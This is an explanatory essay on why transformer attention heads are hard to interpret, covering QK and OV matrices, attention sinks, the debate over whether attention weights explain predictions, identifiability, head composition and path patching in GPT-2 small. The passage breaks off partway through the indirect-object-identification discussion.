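# Why transformer attention is hard to interpret: noisy information flow and the arbitrary coordinates of keys, queries and values

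## What does an attention head do?

A transformer is a type of neural network, and the large language models in wide use today are mostly transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Its distinguishing part is attention, the operation that carries information from one place in a text to another. Engineers don't specify what each piece of a model's attention should fetch, because the model learns this in training. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out what the model has learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

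An attention head is the unit that carries information between tokens. For any text, it produces a table of numbers between 0 and 1 that records how much each token draws on every other. The details of the computation make this table hard to interpret, even though it is easy to look at and makes attention seem at first like the most legible part of the network.

### From text to prediction

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. From then on it keeps one vector per token, and every layer adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*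 (2025) gives the update for one token as

r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ),

where r is the token's vector, ℓ counts the layers, and the other two terms are what the layer adds. Nothing in this formula overwrites anything. Whatever one layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it, so a head many layers further on can still recover it.

The term Attn comes from the layer's attention heads, which use the vectors of other tokens. The term MLP (for multilayer perceptron) comes from a block that processes each token separately. This block multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (such as setting negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. Each number just after the nonlinear function is a neuron. Vaswani and colleagues used 2,048 neurons per layer with a residual stream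 of 512 numbers. Because the MLP block processes tokens separately, information moves between tokens only through attention.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix and obtains a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The final vector is a sum and the multiplication is linear, so each logit also splits into a sum, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, spell out: one contribution from every head, one from every MLP block, and one from the vector that the model first looked up. (This leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector each time a layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues fold everything but the scale factor into the neighbouring matrices and then mostly ignore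 it.)

### One head on three tokens

In a toy example, a single attention head processes the last token of "Anna lost her", from which the model must predict the next word. The residual stream has only three numbers, and the vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "Anna", (0, 1, 0) for "lost" and (0, 0, 1) for "her". The first coordinate therefore represents only "Anna". Coordinates in a real residual stream have no such assigned meanings, because the architecture doesn't favor any set of axes there (it has no privileged basis).

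The head has four matrices of weights. With three of them it computes three short vectors for each token x:

q = W_Q x,  k = W_K x,  v = W_V x.

The query q encodes the information to find for a token, the key k encodes what a token can be matched on, and the value v encodes the information a token passes on. Suppose each has two numbers, and W_Q has the rows (0, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 1), W_K has the rows (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −2), and W_V has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0). The query of "her" is then (2, 1), and the head compares it with the key of each token.

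| Token | Key | Score q·k | Score ÷ √2 | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.85 | (1, 2) |
| lost | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 | (0, 1) |
| her | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | (1, 0) |

The score is the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. For "Anna", it is 2·2 + 1·0 = 4. The head then divides the score by the square root of the head dimension, here √2, because vectors with more entries tend to produce larger scores. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of their dot product equals the number of entries. Large scores push softmax into a region where it hardly responds to small changes, and Vaswani and colleagues, who gave this reason for the scaling, suspected that this hurts training. Their heads had 64 dimensions, so they divided by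 8.

Softmax now turns the scores into shares. It raises e to the power of each score, which gives about 16.9, 2.0 and 1, and divides each result by their total of 19.9. "Anna" receives 85 percent of the attention. The head mixes the values in these proportions:

0.85·(1, 2) + 0.10·(0, 1) + 0.05·(1, 0) = (0.90, 1.80).

The fourth matrix, W_O, turns the mixture into a vector with three coordinates, like those in the residual stream. With rows (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), it produces (1.80, 0, 0.90). The model adds this to the vector of "her", which becomes (1.80, 0, 1.90). The first coordinate, which was large only at "Anna" before, is now large at "her" too, and in this sense the head has moved information from one token to another.

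The head does the same for every token in the text, with each token in turn as the destination. Tokens after the destination get a score of minus infinity, and hence a weight of exactly zero, because the model could otherwise look up the token it is supposed to predict. The full table of weights, one row for each destination, is the head's attention pattern.

### Where to attend and what to write

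Queries and keys only ever occur together, in a dot product. For a destination token i and a source token j, the score before the division is

(W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j,

and the product in the middle, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, contains everything the head needs in order to decide where to attend. Elhage and colleagues call it the QK matrix. In the toy head its rows are (0, 1, −2), (2, 0, 1) and (4, 1, 0). The last row holds the scores of "her" against the three tokens, and it takes no query or key to read them off.

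The other half of the head collapses in the same way. Mixing the values acts across tokens, while W_V and W_O act on each token's vector separately, so the order of the steps makes no difference and the output at token i is

Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j,

with A_ij for the attention weight that i gives to j. The product W_OV = W_O W_V is the OV matrix, and it determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. In the toy head it sends "Anna" to (2, 0, 1), "lost" to (1, 0, 0) and "her" to (0, 0, 1); weighted by 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, these add up to the same (1.80, 0, 0.90) as before.

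Real models never compute the two products, because doing so would take more computation. With the sizes used by Vaswani and colleagues, W_Q and W_K hold 65,536 numbers between them, while their product holds 262,144. The product contains no more information, because its rank, the number of independent directions it acts on, cannot exceed the head dimension. In the toy QK matrix, for example, the third row is the first row plus twice the second. A head in a large model therefore reads from and writes to a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 directions out of thousands.

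A head uses the QK matrix to determine where to attend and the OV matrix to determine what information to move, and this separation limits what it can do. For a given attention weight, what a destination token receives from a source token depends only on the source. Elhage and colleagues give an example from models with a single layer of attention and no MLP blocks. Suppose one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The QK matrix must make both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV matrix must make "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The same head then necessarily also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

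Many models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. The effective QK matrix therefore changes with the distance between two tokens, while the OV matrix stays the same.

A layer has many heads; Vaswani and colleagues used eight. They described the layer as stacking the heads' results into one long vector and multiplying it by a large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, W_O, which turns the multiplication into a sum of each head's result times its own W_O. The heads in a layer therefore work without access to each other's output, and each adds its own term to the residual stream.

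### Features and interventions

Researchers use the term "features" to describe what a network's activations, the numbers it computes on a particular input, represent. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the term has no agreed definition, but say most authors mean a property of the input that a person can recognise. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give "is written in French" as an example and represent each feature by a direction in activation space. On this view, an activation vector is roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present. This view is widely used, but it is still a hypothesis about how real networks work.

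Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so some feature directions have to overlap. In the smallest example from Shi and colleagues, a single number holds two features, one as +1 and the other as −1. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately makes errors only when both features are present. If each feature occurs independently in 1 input out of 100, both occur together in 1 out of 10,000. There is ample opportunity for superposition in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the stream receives output from about 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

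A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to undo superposition. It learns a large stock of features from unlabelled activations and re-expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few active ones. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that its middle layer is therefore wider than the layers of the model under study, whereas an ordinary autoencoder's middle layer is narrower than its input. The results are estimates and need checking. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

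Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), expects the OV matrix of a copying head to turn a feature X into "say X", a feature that pushes the model to output X. In a head that attends to the previous token, he expects the OV matrix to turn X into "the previous token was X". A later head can use that feature in its own keys, which is one form of what researchers call composition. Olah presents this as informal thinking, and real heads may not follow these patterns exactly.

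A feature that someone can describe well in words may still have no influence on the output. Testing whether it does requires intervening on the network. In ablation, researchers replace a component's output with zero or with its average over many texts, and measure what changes. Ferrando and colleagues point out that ablation, especially zeroing, can put the network into a state that no text would produce, where its behaviour is poor evidence of how it normally works.

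Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on another text. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, copying the output of one MLP block from one run into another flips the prediction from "Italy" to "France". The choice of the other text matters because the experiment can only reveal the effect of what differs between the two texts.

### Why the computation is hard to read

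The first difficulty in interpreting attention is the number of ways information can move. An attention edge is one possible movement, by a given head, from a given source token to a given destination token. The small models in Elhage and colleagues typically have 12 heads in a layer and take up to 2,048 tokens of text, which makes about 25 million edges in a single layer. Softmax gives each edge a weight above zero, because no power of e is zero, so nearly all of them carry something. In the toy example, "lost" and "her" supply 15 percent of the mixture only because the query's total weight of 1 has to be spread over all three tokens. Most edges matter little to any given output, so explaining that output requires finding the few that matter.

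Another problem is that the coordinates of queries and keys are arbitrary. If we double the first row of W_Q in the toy head and halve the first row of W_K, the query of "her" changes from (2, 1) to (4, 1) and the key of "Anna" from (2, 0) to (1, 0), but their dot product is still 4. Every other score also stays the same, so the model behaves identically. Infinitely many other pairs of matrices give the same QK matrix, so anyone who interprets the first coordinate of the query is interpreting a number that the model's behaviour does not determine. The same is true of values, because W_V and W_O can be rescaled in the same way without changing their product.

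## Does a large attention weight mean that information was moved?

In a model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, the second to two tokens, and the nth to n. One head therefore has 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 attention edges on n tokens. OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. It has 144 × 120 = 17,280 edges on a sentence of 15 tokens and about 72 million on 1,000 tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 heads and about 8 billion edges on 1,000 tokens.

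There are too many edges to inspect them all, but keeping only those with large attention weights is an unreliable way to narrow them down. A weight only scales the vector W_OV x_j that the head takes from a source token, and that vector can be close to zero even when the weight is large. This is very common in trained language models, in large part because of softmax.

### Heads with nothing to fetch

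Suppose a destination token can attend to ten tokens, including itself, and none matches its query, so every score is 0. The weights must still add up to 1, so each token gets a weight of 0.1, and the head adds the average of ten unrelated vectors to the residual stream.

A head's output stays small if most of its attention goes to a token whose value is close to zero. Suppose the first token has such a value, and a key that scores 4 against almost any query. If the other nine tokens score 0, the first token receives 86 percent of the attention and the others receive 1.6 percent each. If one of the nine is a real match and scores 8, it receives 98 percent and the first token's share falls to 2 percent. The first token therefore keeps the head's output small unless another token matches strongly.

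Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, gave such tokens the name attention sinks. They wanted to run language models on endless text and, to save memory, kept the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. The models broke down as soon as the first tokens dropped out of memory. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is 5 when a model's predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among five tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with the last 1,024 tokens in memory, and 5.40 with the first four tokens and the last 1,020. With line breaks in place of the first four tokens, it was still only 5.60. So the content of these tokens hardly mattered, although the model could not do without them. (The damage varied between models. In a similar test the perplexity of Falcon-7B rose only from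 12.12 to 17.90, and that of Llama-2-7B from 9.59 to about 3,360.)

The ten-token example shows that a token can be indispensable even though it passes on almost nothing. If we delete the first token, the other nine share all the attention, and each one's share rises from 1.6 percent to 11 percent. The head should be off, but it now writes a mixture of unrelated vectors at seven times their former strength.

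Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured how common sinks are. For each head, they averaged the weight that a text's tokens give to the first token and counted the head as having a sink if the average exceeded 0.3. The table shows the percentage of heads with a sink on texts of 64 tokens.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
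|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0 |

The sinks mostly persist in random tokens, even though these have no meaning to attend to. The zeros in the last column occur in models that encode position only by rotating queries and keys. In these models, a text that repeats one token produces the same residual stream vector at every position, so every token looks like a first token and the attention spreads over all of them. GPT-2 adds a separate vector for each position, so its first token remains distinguishable.

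Gu and colleagues also examined why the first token becomes a sink in Llama 3 8B. From an early layer on, its residual stream vector is far longer than those of other tokens, but its value vectors are much shorter. Its keys are also short, which should lower its attention scores, but the scores are high because the keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the attention weight on the first token jumps around layer 2, where its residual stream vector suddenly becomes long. This suggests that the long vector triggers the sink, though timing alone can't establish it.

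### Artefact or brake

Xiao and colleagues attributed sinks to softmax. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it has to put them somewhere, and the first tokens are the only ones that every later token can attend to. Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by training models of about 60 million parameters. In one experiment, they gave each head an extra learned key whose value they fixed at zero. 73 percent of heads then had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token, while the prediction error stayed practically the same. When they fixed the extra value at a long vector instead, the sink moved back to the first token. So training produces a sink at a position whose key matches most queries and whose value adds little to the output, and the first token has no other special role.

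They also replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. A head can then give every token a weight near zero, which effectively turns the head off. The share of heads with sinks fell from 18 percent to under 1 percent, and sinks returned when the researchers rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to 1. In models with a billion parameters, the share fell from 45 to 2.5 percent, while prediction error rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. This is the best evidence that the sum-to-one rule causes sinks, and some newer architectures build on it.

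On this view a sink is an artefact. Its strength also depends on training settings unrelated to language. In small models trained by Gu and colleagues, a stronger penalty on large parameters (weight decay) raised the share of heads with a sink from 18 to 41 percent. Still stronger penalties damaged the model, and the sinks disappeared. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that higher learning rates also strengthen sinks.

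Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, ask instead what sinks are good for. Every attention layer mixes the vectors of different tokens. Over many layers and long texts, repeated mixing makes the vectors more and more alike, until the model can no longer tell tokens apart. They measure this mixing by how much a small change in one token's initial vector can alter another token's final vector, and derive an upper limit on that effect. The limit is a constant times a sum over all routes from the first token to the second through the layers, where each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although the change would also affect them. Attention to a sink leaves less weight for all the other routes. Sinks therefore slow the mixing, and they should be stronger in larger models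 and in models trained on longer texts, where there are more routes.

There is good evidence that training on longer texts produces more attention sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models on the same number of tokens, split into pieces of different lengths. Models trained only on 128-token pieces developed practically no sinks, while those trained on longer pieces developed many. All reached a similar prediction error.

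The evidence on whether larger models have more sinks is less clear. Gu and colleagues compared five families of models and found more sinks in the larger members of only one, Pythia. Their threshold of 0.3 may have hidden a trend, because almost every head in Llama 3 8B already passes it. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found sinks in 46 percent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73 percent in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model. Even if the trend is real, it does little to help someone interpret a large model, because the number of heads below the 0.8 threshold still grows from about 550 in the 8B model to about 3,500 in the 405B model.

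Barbero and colleagues also changed one word in a text given to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread. It spread much further after they removed the special token that marks the start of the text. It is hard to know how much of this extra spread is due to lost protection against mixing, because models trained with a fixed start token tend to fail without it. In one of their own small models, removing the token eliminated the sinks but also raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.

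The two accounts are compatible. A transformer needs some way to switch a head off, and training with softmax produces a sink that does this. The sigmoid models suggest that a head doesn't need a sink if it has another way to write nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims to prove, using tasks that depend on a trigger, that sinks are necessary, and its title limits the claim to softmax. Barbero and colleagues examined a clear example of a head that switches off this way, in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the start token's is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest.

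Some sinks may still carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, cites work that treats the sink as a way of doing nothing, but also a recent analysis in which the sink carries global information that shapes the output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that sinks that look alike in a plot can come from different computations, with some suppressing a head's output and others giving tokens a shared place to exchange information. Sinks also behave differently in masked diffusion models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that sinks in these models move or vanish between passes, and that masking the strongest ones has little effect on performance.

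### Weighting attention by the length of the value

A large weight can fall on a value vector that is close to zero, so an obvious correction is to multiply each weight by the length of its value vector. Suppose a head gives weight 0.8 to a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and weight 0.2 to a token whose value vector has length 5. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the second contributes one of length 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. A plot of the weights would make the first token look four times as important, although it contributes less than a tenth as much.

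*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) applied this correction to BERT, a 2018 transformer that reads a text in both directions at once. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads give large weights to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage, and that changing these weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. They guessed that a head attends to the separator when its usual function doesn't apply. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and computed the length of A_ij W_OV x_j (with bias terms included) for every edge. By this measure the separator contributes little, because its large weights tend to multiply short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, where −1 would mean that the largest weights always fall on the shortest vectors, and only −0.06 for ordinary words.

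BERT's heads also gave shorter vectors to common words than to rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, whereas frequency had almost no relation to the attention weights (0.06). In a German-to-English translation system, vector lengths showed which German word corresponded to which English word more accurately than the weights did.

Elhage and colleagues use a similar correction in their plots of "value-weighted attention patterns". They multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector W_V x_j, before the output matrix W_O acts on it. This length depends on the arbitrary coordinates of the values. In the toy head from the previous section, the values of "lost" and "her" are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so both have length 1. If we multiply the first row of W_V by 10 and divide the first column of W_O by 10, the head's output does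 not change, but the value of "her" now has length 10. The length after W_O, which Kobayashi and colleagues use, is 1 for both tokens in either version. That makes it safer for comparing edges, although in practice both methods expose heads that give a token a large weight but move little information from it.

Length is still a crude measure of information. Later layers read some directions of the residual stream more than others, so a vector of length 5 may have no effect if no later layer reads its direction, while one of length 0.08 may change a prediction. Contributions can also cancel. If two edges add the vectors (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each vector has length 3, but their sum is zero. This can happen within a head, between heads, or across layers, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads remove information that earlier layers wrote.

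Lengths can mislead even when nothing cancels. Suppose every source vector is the sum of a part c that is the same for all tokens and a small part d_j that differs. Because the weights sum to 1, the head's output is

Σ_j A_ij (c + d_j) = c + Σ_j A_ij d_j,

and the head adds c wherever it attends. If c is long, every edge looks important, yet only the small parts d_j depend on the source.

A vector's purpose may become clear only in a later layer. Elhage and colleagues give induction heads as an example. In "Anna lost her keys. Anna", an induction head at the second "Anna" finds the token that followed the first, "lost", and raises its probability as the next word. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that has written "the previous token was Anna" into the residual stream of "lost". Someone who looks only at the induction head's pattern learns that it attended to "lost" and predicted a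 repetition. But the earlier head's edge from "Anna" to "lost" made the match possible, and you can't tell that from the edge's attention weight or the length of the vector it carried.

### Is attention an explanation?

In 2019 researchers were arguing over whether attention weights explain a model's output. Most of them studied the BiLSTM, a recurrent network older than the transformer. It reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors into one, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. Many papers presented the attention weights as showing which words had led to the prediction.

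In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a model's predictions, words with large weights should also be important by other measures, and different weights should give different predictions. They tested both claims on classification, question answering and inference between sentences.

The comparison ranked words by attention weight and by two other measures: how strongly the output responds to small changes in the word (its gradient), and how much the output changes when the word is left out (its leave-one-out score). Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, the attention ranking had a τ of 0.37 with the gradient ranking and about 0.3 with the leave-one-out ranking. On newsgroup posts, τ was only around 0.1. The gradients and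 leave-one-out scores generally agreed much better with each other than either did with attention.

Jain and Wallace then changed the weights of trained models and held everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference. In one negative review, the model's largest weight was on "waste", and its output was 0.01, where 0 means negative. Random shuffles changed this output by a median of 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same output. But changing the weights did change the prediction for hospital records that indicated diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis.

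Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other measures convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A trained model computes its weights with parameters learned together with its other parts. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text without computing them from these parameters, so they had not shown that any actual model would produce them. A yes-or-no prediction also depends on a single number, so it is unsurprising that the weights on the 179 tokens of an average IMDb review can be rearranged without changing it. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as offering an explanation and never claimed that it was the only one.

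They also ran their own tests. First they fixed all attention weights at the same value and retrained the models. On one set of news articles, the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. A model that performs about as well without learned attention is of little use for testing whether learned attention explains anything, so they dropped the two news datasets. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so learned attention did contribute there.

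Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simpler network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and combined its results using weights from various sources. If the BiLSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should not help this network. The adversarial weights in the last row come from a model they trained to predict like the original while attending differently. This avoids choosing weights separately for each text, which they had objected to.

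| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights beat equal weights on all four datasets, and they beat the weights that the simple network learned for itself, so they evidently contain some information about which words matter. The adversarial weights did much worse on three of the four datasets. On the anemia records, however, they did just as well as the BiLSTM's weights, so on that dataset a model with different attention was as good a guide to which words matter as the original.

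The adversarial models' attention weights also differed less from the originals than the weights Jain and Wallace had constructed did. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) still takes the existence of these models as a sign that attention does not always explain a prediction faithfully. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that when Serrano and Smith set the largest attention weight to zero, the prediction often stayed the same. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side has definitive theoretical support.

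I think the exchange refutes the broad claim in Jain and Wallace's title, because the trained attention weights helped an unrelated network and arbitrary weights would not have. But I think it supports the narrower claim that a large weight is not enough to show that a prediction depended on a token. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are also an imperfect standard and that unimportant words may have added noise to their correlations. Still, Wiegreffe and Pinter did not dispute the poor agreement between attention weights and other measures of importance, and several of the experiments also support the narrower claim.

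The narrower claim is more plausible for transformers than for the networks in the original experiments. Jain and Wallace suspected that τ was low because the vector a BiLSTM produces for a word already contains information about the words around it. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that treats each word separately, τ on the film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. A transformer mixes information between tokens in every attention layer, so when a head in layer 10 attends to "lost", much of what it receives from the residual stream there may have come from other words. To find out whether a particular edge mattered, researchers have to alter it and observe the output.

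### Different weights with the same output

Attention weights can also be a poor guide for a mathematical reason. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), by Gino Brunner and colleagues, shows that when a text is long enough, infinitely many sets of attention weights give exactly the same output.

Suppose a head's values each have two numbers, and four source tokens have the values (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 give the mixture (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The head attends mostly to the first two tokens in one case and mostly to the last two in the other, but this difference can't affect anything later in the model. The first two values have the same sum as the last two, so moving an equal amount of weight from each of the first two tokens to each of the last two doesn't change the mixture.

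In general, a destination token has one weight for each of the n tokens it can see. To keep the output the same, a new set of weights must reproduce the d numbers of the mixed value, where d is the head dimension. This gives d linear equations in n unknowns, which have infinitely many solutions when n is greater than d. Brunner and colleagues state this in terms of the matrix T whose rows are the vectors W_OV x_j. T has rank at most d, so at least n − d independent changes to the weights leave the output unchanged.

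The weights must also sum to 1, which adds one equation, so a solution other than the original is certain to exist once n is at least d + 2. The weights can't be negative either, but softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough change keeps them there. For a head with 64 dimensions in a model that reads from left to right, the argument applies from the 66th token onward. At the 1,000th token, at least 935 independent changes have no effect. The argument doesn't guarantee that the alternatives differ much from the original weights.

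*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) replies that alternative weights should count only if the head could have produced them from its queries and keys. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. With the keys and values held fixed, a head with 64 dimensions can vary its weights only through the 64 numbers of the query. Keeping the output the same imposes 64 equations on those 64 unknowns, which usually have at most isolated solutions, not a continuous range. The head therefore probably could not produce most of the alternatives that Brunner and colleagues describe for that text.

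The reply supports reading the weights as a record of what the head computed, but not as a measure of influence, because the plotted weights still include a part that has no effect. Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting this part and keeping what remains, the "effective attention". In the example with four tokens, both sets of weights reduce to 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 0. The result is unique, but it sums to only 2/3, so it no longer represents shares of the head's attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) considers the problem real for long inputs but objects to this loss. It defines an alternative, "efficient attention", which is meant to be unique and still be a set of shares.

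## How are the information flows that matter found?

The direct way to test an attention edge is to remove it and see whether the output changes. But edges don't all have separate effects, because what one head writes into the residual stream can change where a later head attends and what it passes on. Researchers therefore can't simply test each edge on its own and rank them all, even with enough computing time.

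If a prediction needs both edge A and edge B, removing either one destroys it, so each seems responsible for 100 percent of the prediction and the two effects add up to twice the total. If either edge is enough by itself, removing just one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant, even though removing both destroys the prediction. Real models come close to both cases.

### How heads build on each other

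Because the residual stream is a sum, every earlier head's output contributes to a later head's queries, keys and values. Elhage and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of composition. In query composition, an earlier head's output at the destination token changes the later head's query. In key composition, an earlier head's output at a source token changes the later head's key for that token. Both affect where the later head attends. In value composition, an earlier head's output at a source token changes the information the later head moves from that token.

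The induction head in "Anna lost her keys. Anna" relies on key composition. Let a and l be the vectors that the model looks up for "Anna" and "lost", and let P be the OV matrix of the previous-token head. Once that head has attended from "lost" to the first "Anna", the residual stream of "lost" is roughly l + Pa (other heads add terms too). The induction head's score for "lost", with the second "Anna" as the destination, is then

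aᵀ W_QK (l + Pa) = aᵀ W_QK l + aᵀ W_QK P a.

The first term compares "Anna" with "lost" and need not be large. The second compares "Anna" with "Anna", and training can make this kind of term large whenever the two tokens are the same. If we remove the previous-token head's edge, the second term disappears and the induction head no longer attends to "lost". If we remove the induction head's edge, we lose the same prediction, so testing the edges one at a time counts one effect twice.

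The mechanism doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help. When the current token has not occurred before, these heads attend to the first token as a sink.

Value composition leaves the later head's attention pattern unchanged, so the two heads act like one head whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. For example, two previous-token heads in a row carry information forward by two tokens. Elhage and colleagues call this combination a virtual attention head.

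There are many of these combinations. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads, 9,504 combinations of two heads in different layers, and 380,160 combinations of three. If information can pass through any one of the 12 heads in a layer or skip the layer, it has 13 options per layer and 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³, routes through the model. This count excludes the many source tokens each head can draw on and the additional routes through the MLP blocks.

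Even if each route contributes very little, the total might be large. Elhage and colleagues checked this in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. They recorded its attention patterns, then ran it again with the patterns held fixed and removed only the contributions that had passed through two heads in sequence. The prediction error hardly changed, but they suspected that these two-head paths, called virtual heads, would matter more in larger models.

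Even this small model had more composition than they first reported. They had measured composition by multiplying the matrices of two heads and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the originals. Their diagram showed the induction heads relying almost entirely on a single previous-token head, but they later found a bug in the software behind it. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

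### Tracing one prediction in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced one behaviour, called indirect object identification, through the attention heads of GPT-2 small. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The task has since become a standard test for methods of this kind.

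They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their metric was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The average difference across 100,000 prompts was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of prompts.

Patching also needs a second, corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues kept the template but used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so neither of the first two is the obvious answer.

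Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for every later component at once. It can show that a head matters, but not whether the head affects the logits directly or through another head. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which tests the effect of one head on one chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original prompt again, but let the receiver get the chosen head's output from the corrupted prompt. The change may travel through the residual stream and the MLP blocks, while the other heads on the way keep their original outputs.
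3. Recompute everything after the receiver, measure the logit difference, and average the change over many prompts.

Wang and colleagues started with the logits as the receiver and worked backwards. Patching three heads in the last layers sharply lowered the logit difference. From the final token, these heads give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that the heads copy what they attend to, Wang and colleagues applied the heads' OV matrices directly to the vectors of names. In over 95 percent of cases, the same name was among the five tokens with the highest logits, compared with under 20 percent for an average head. They called these three heads name movers. Two other heads had the opposite effect, lowering the logit of the name they attend to.

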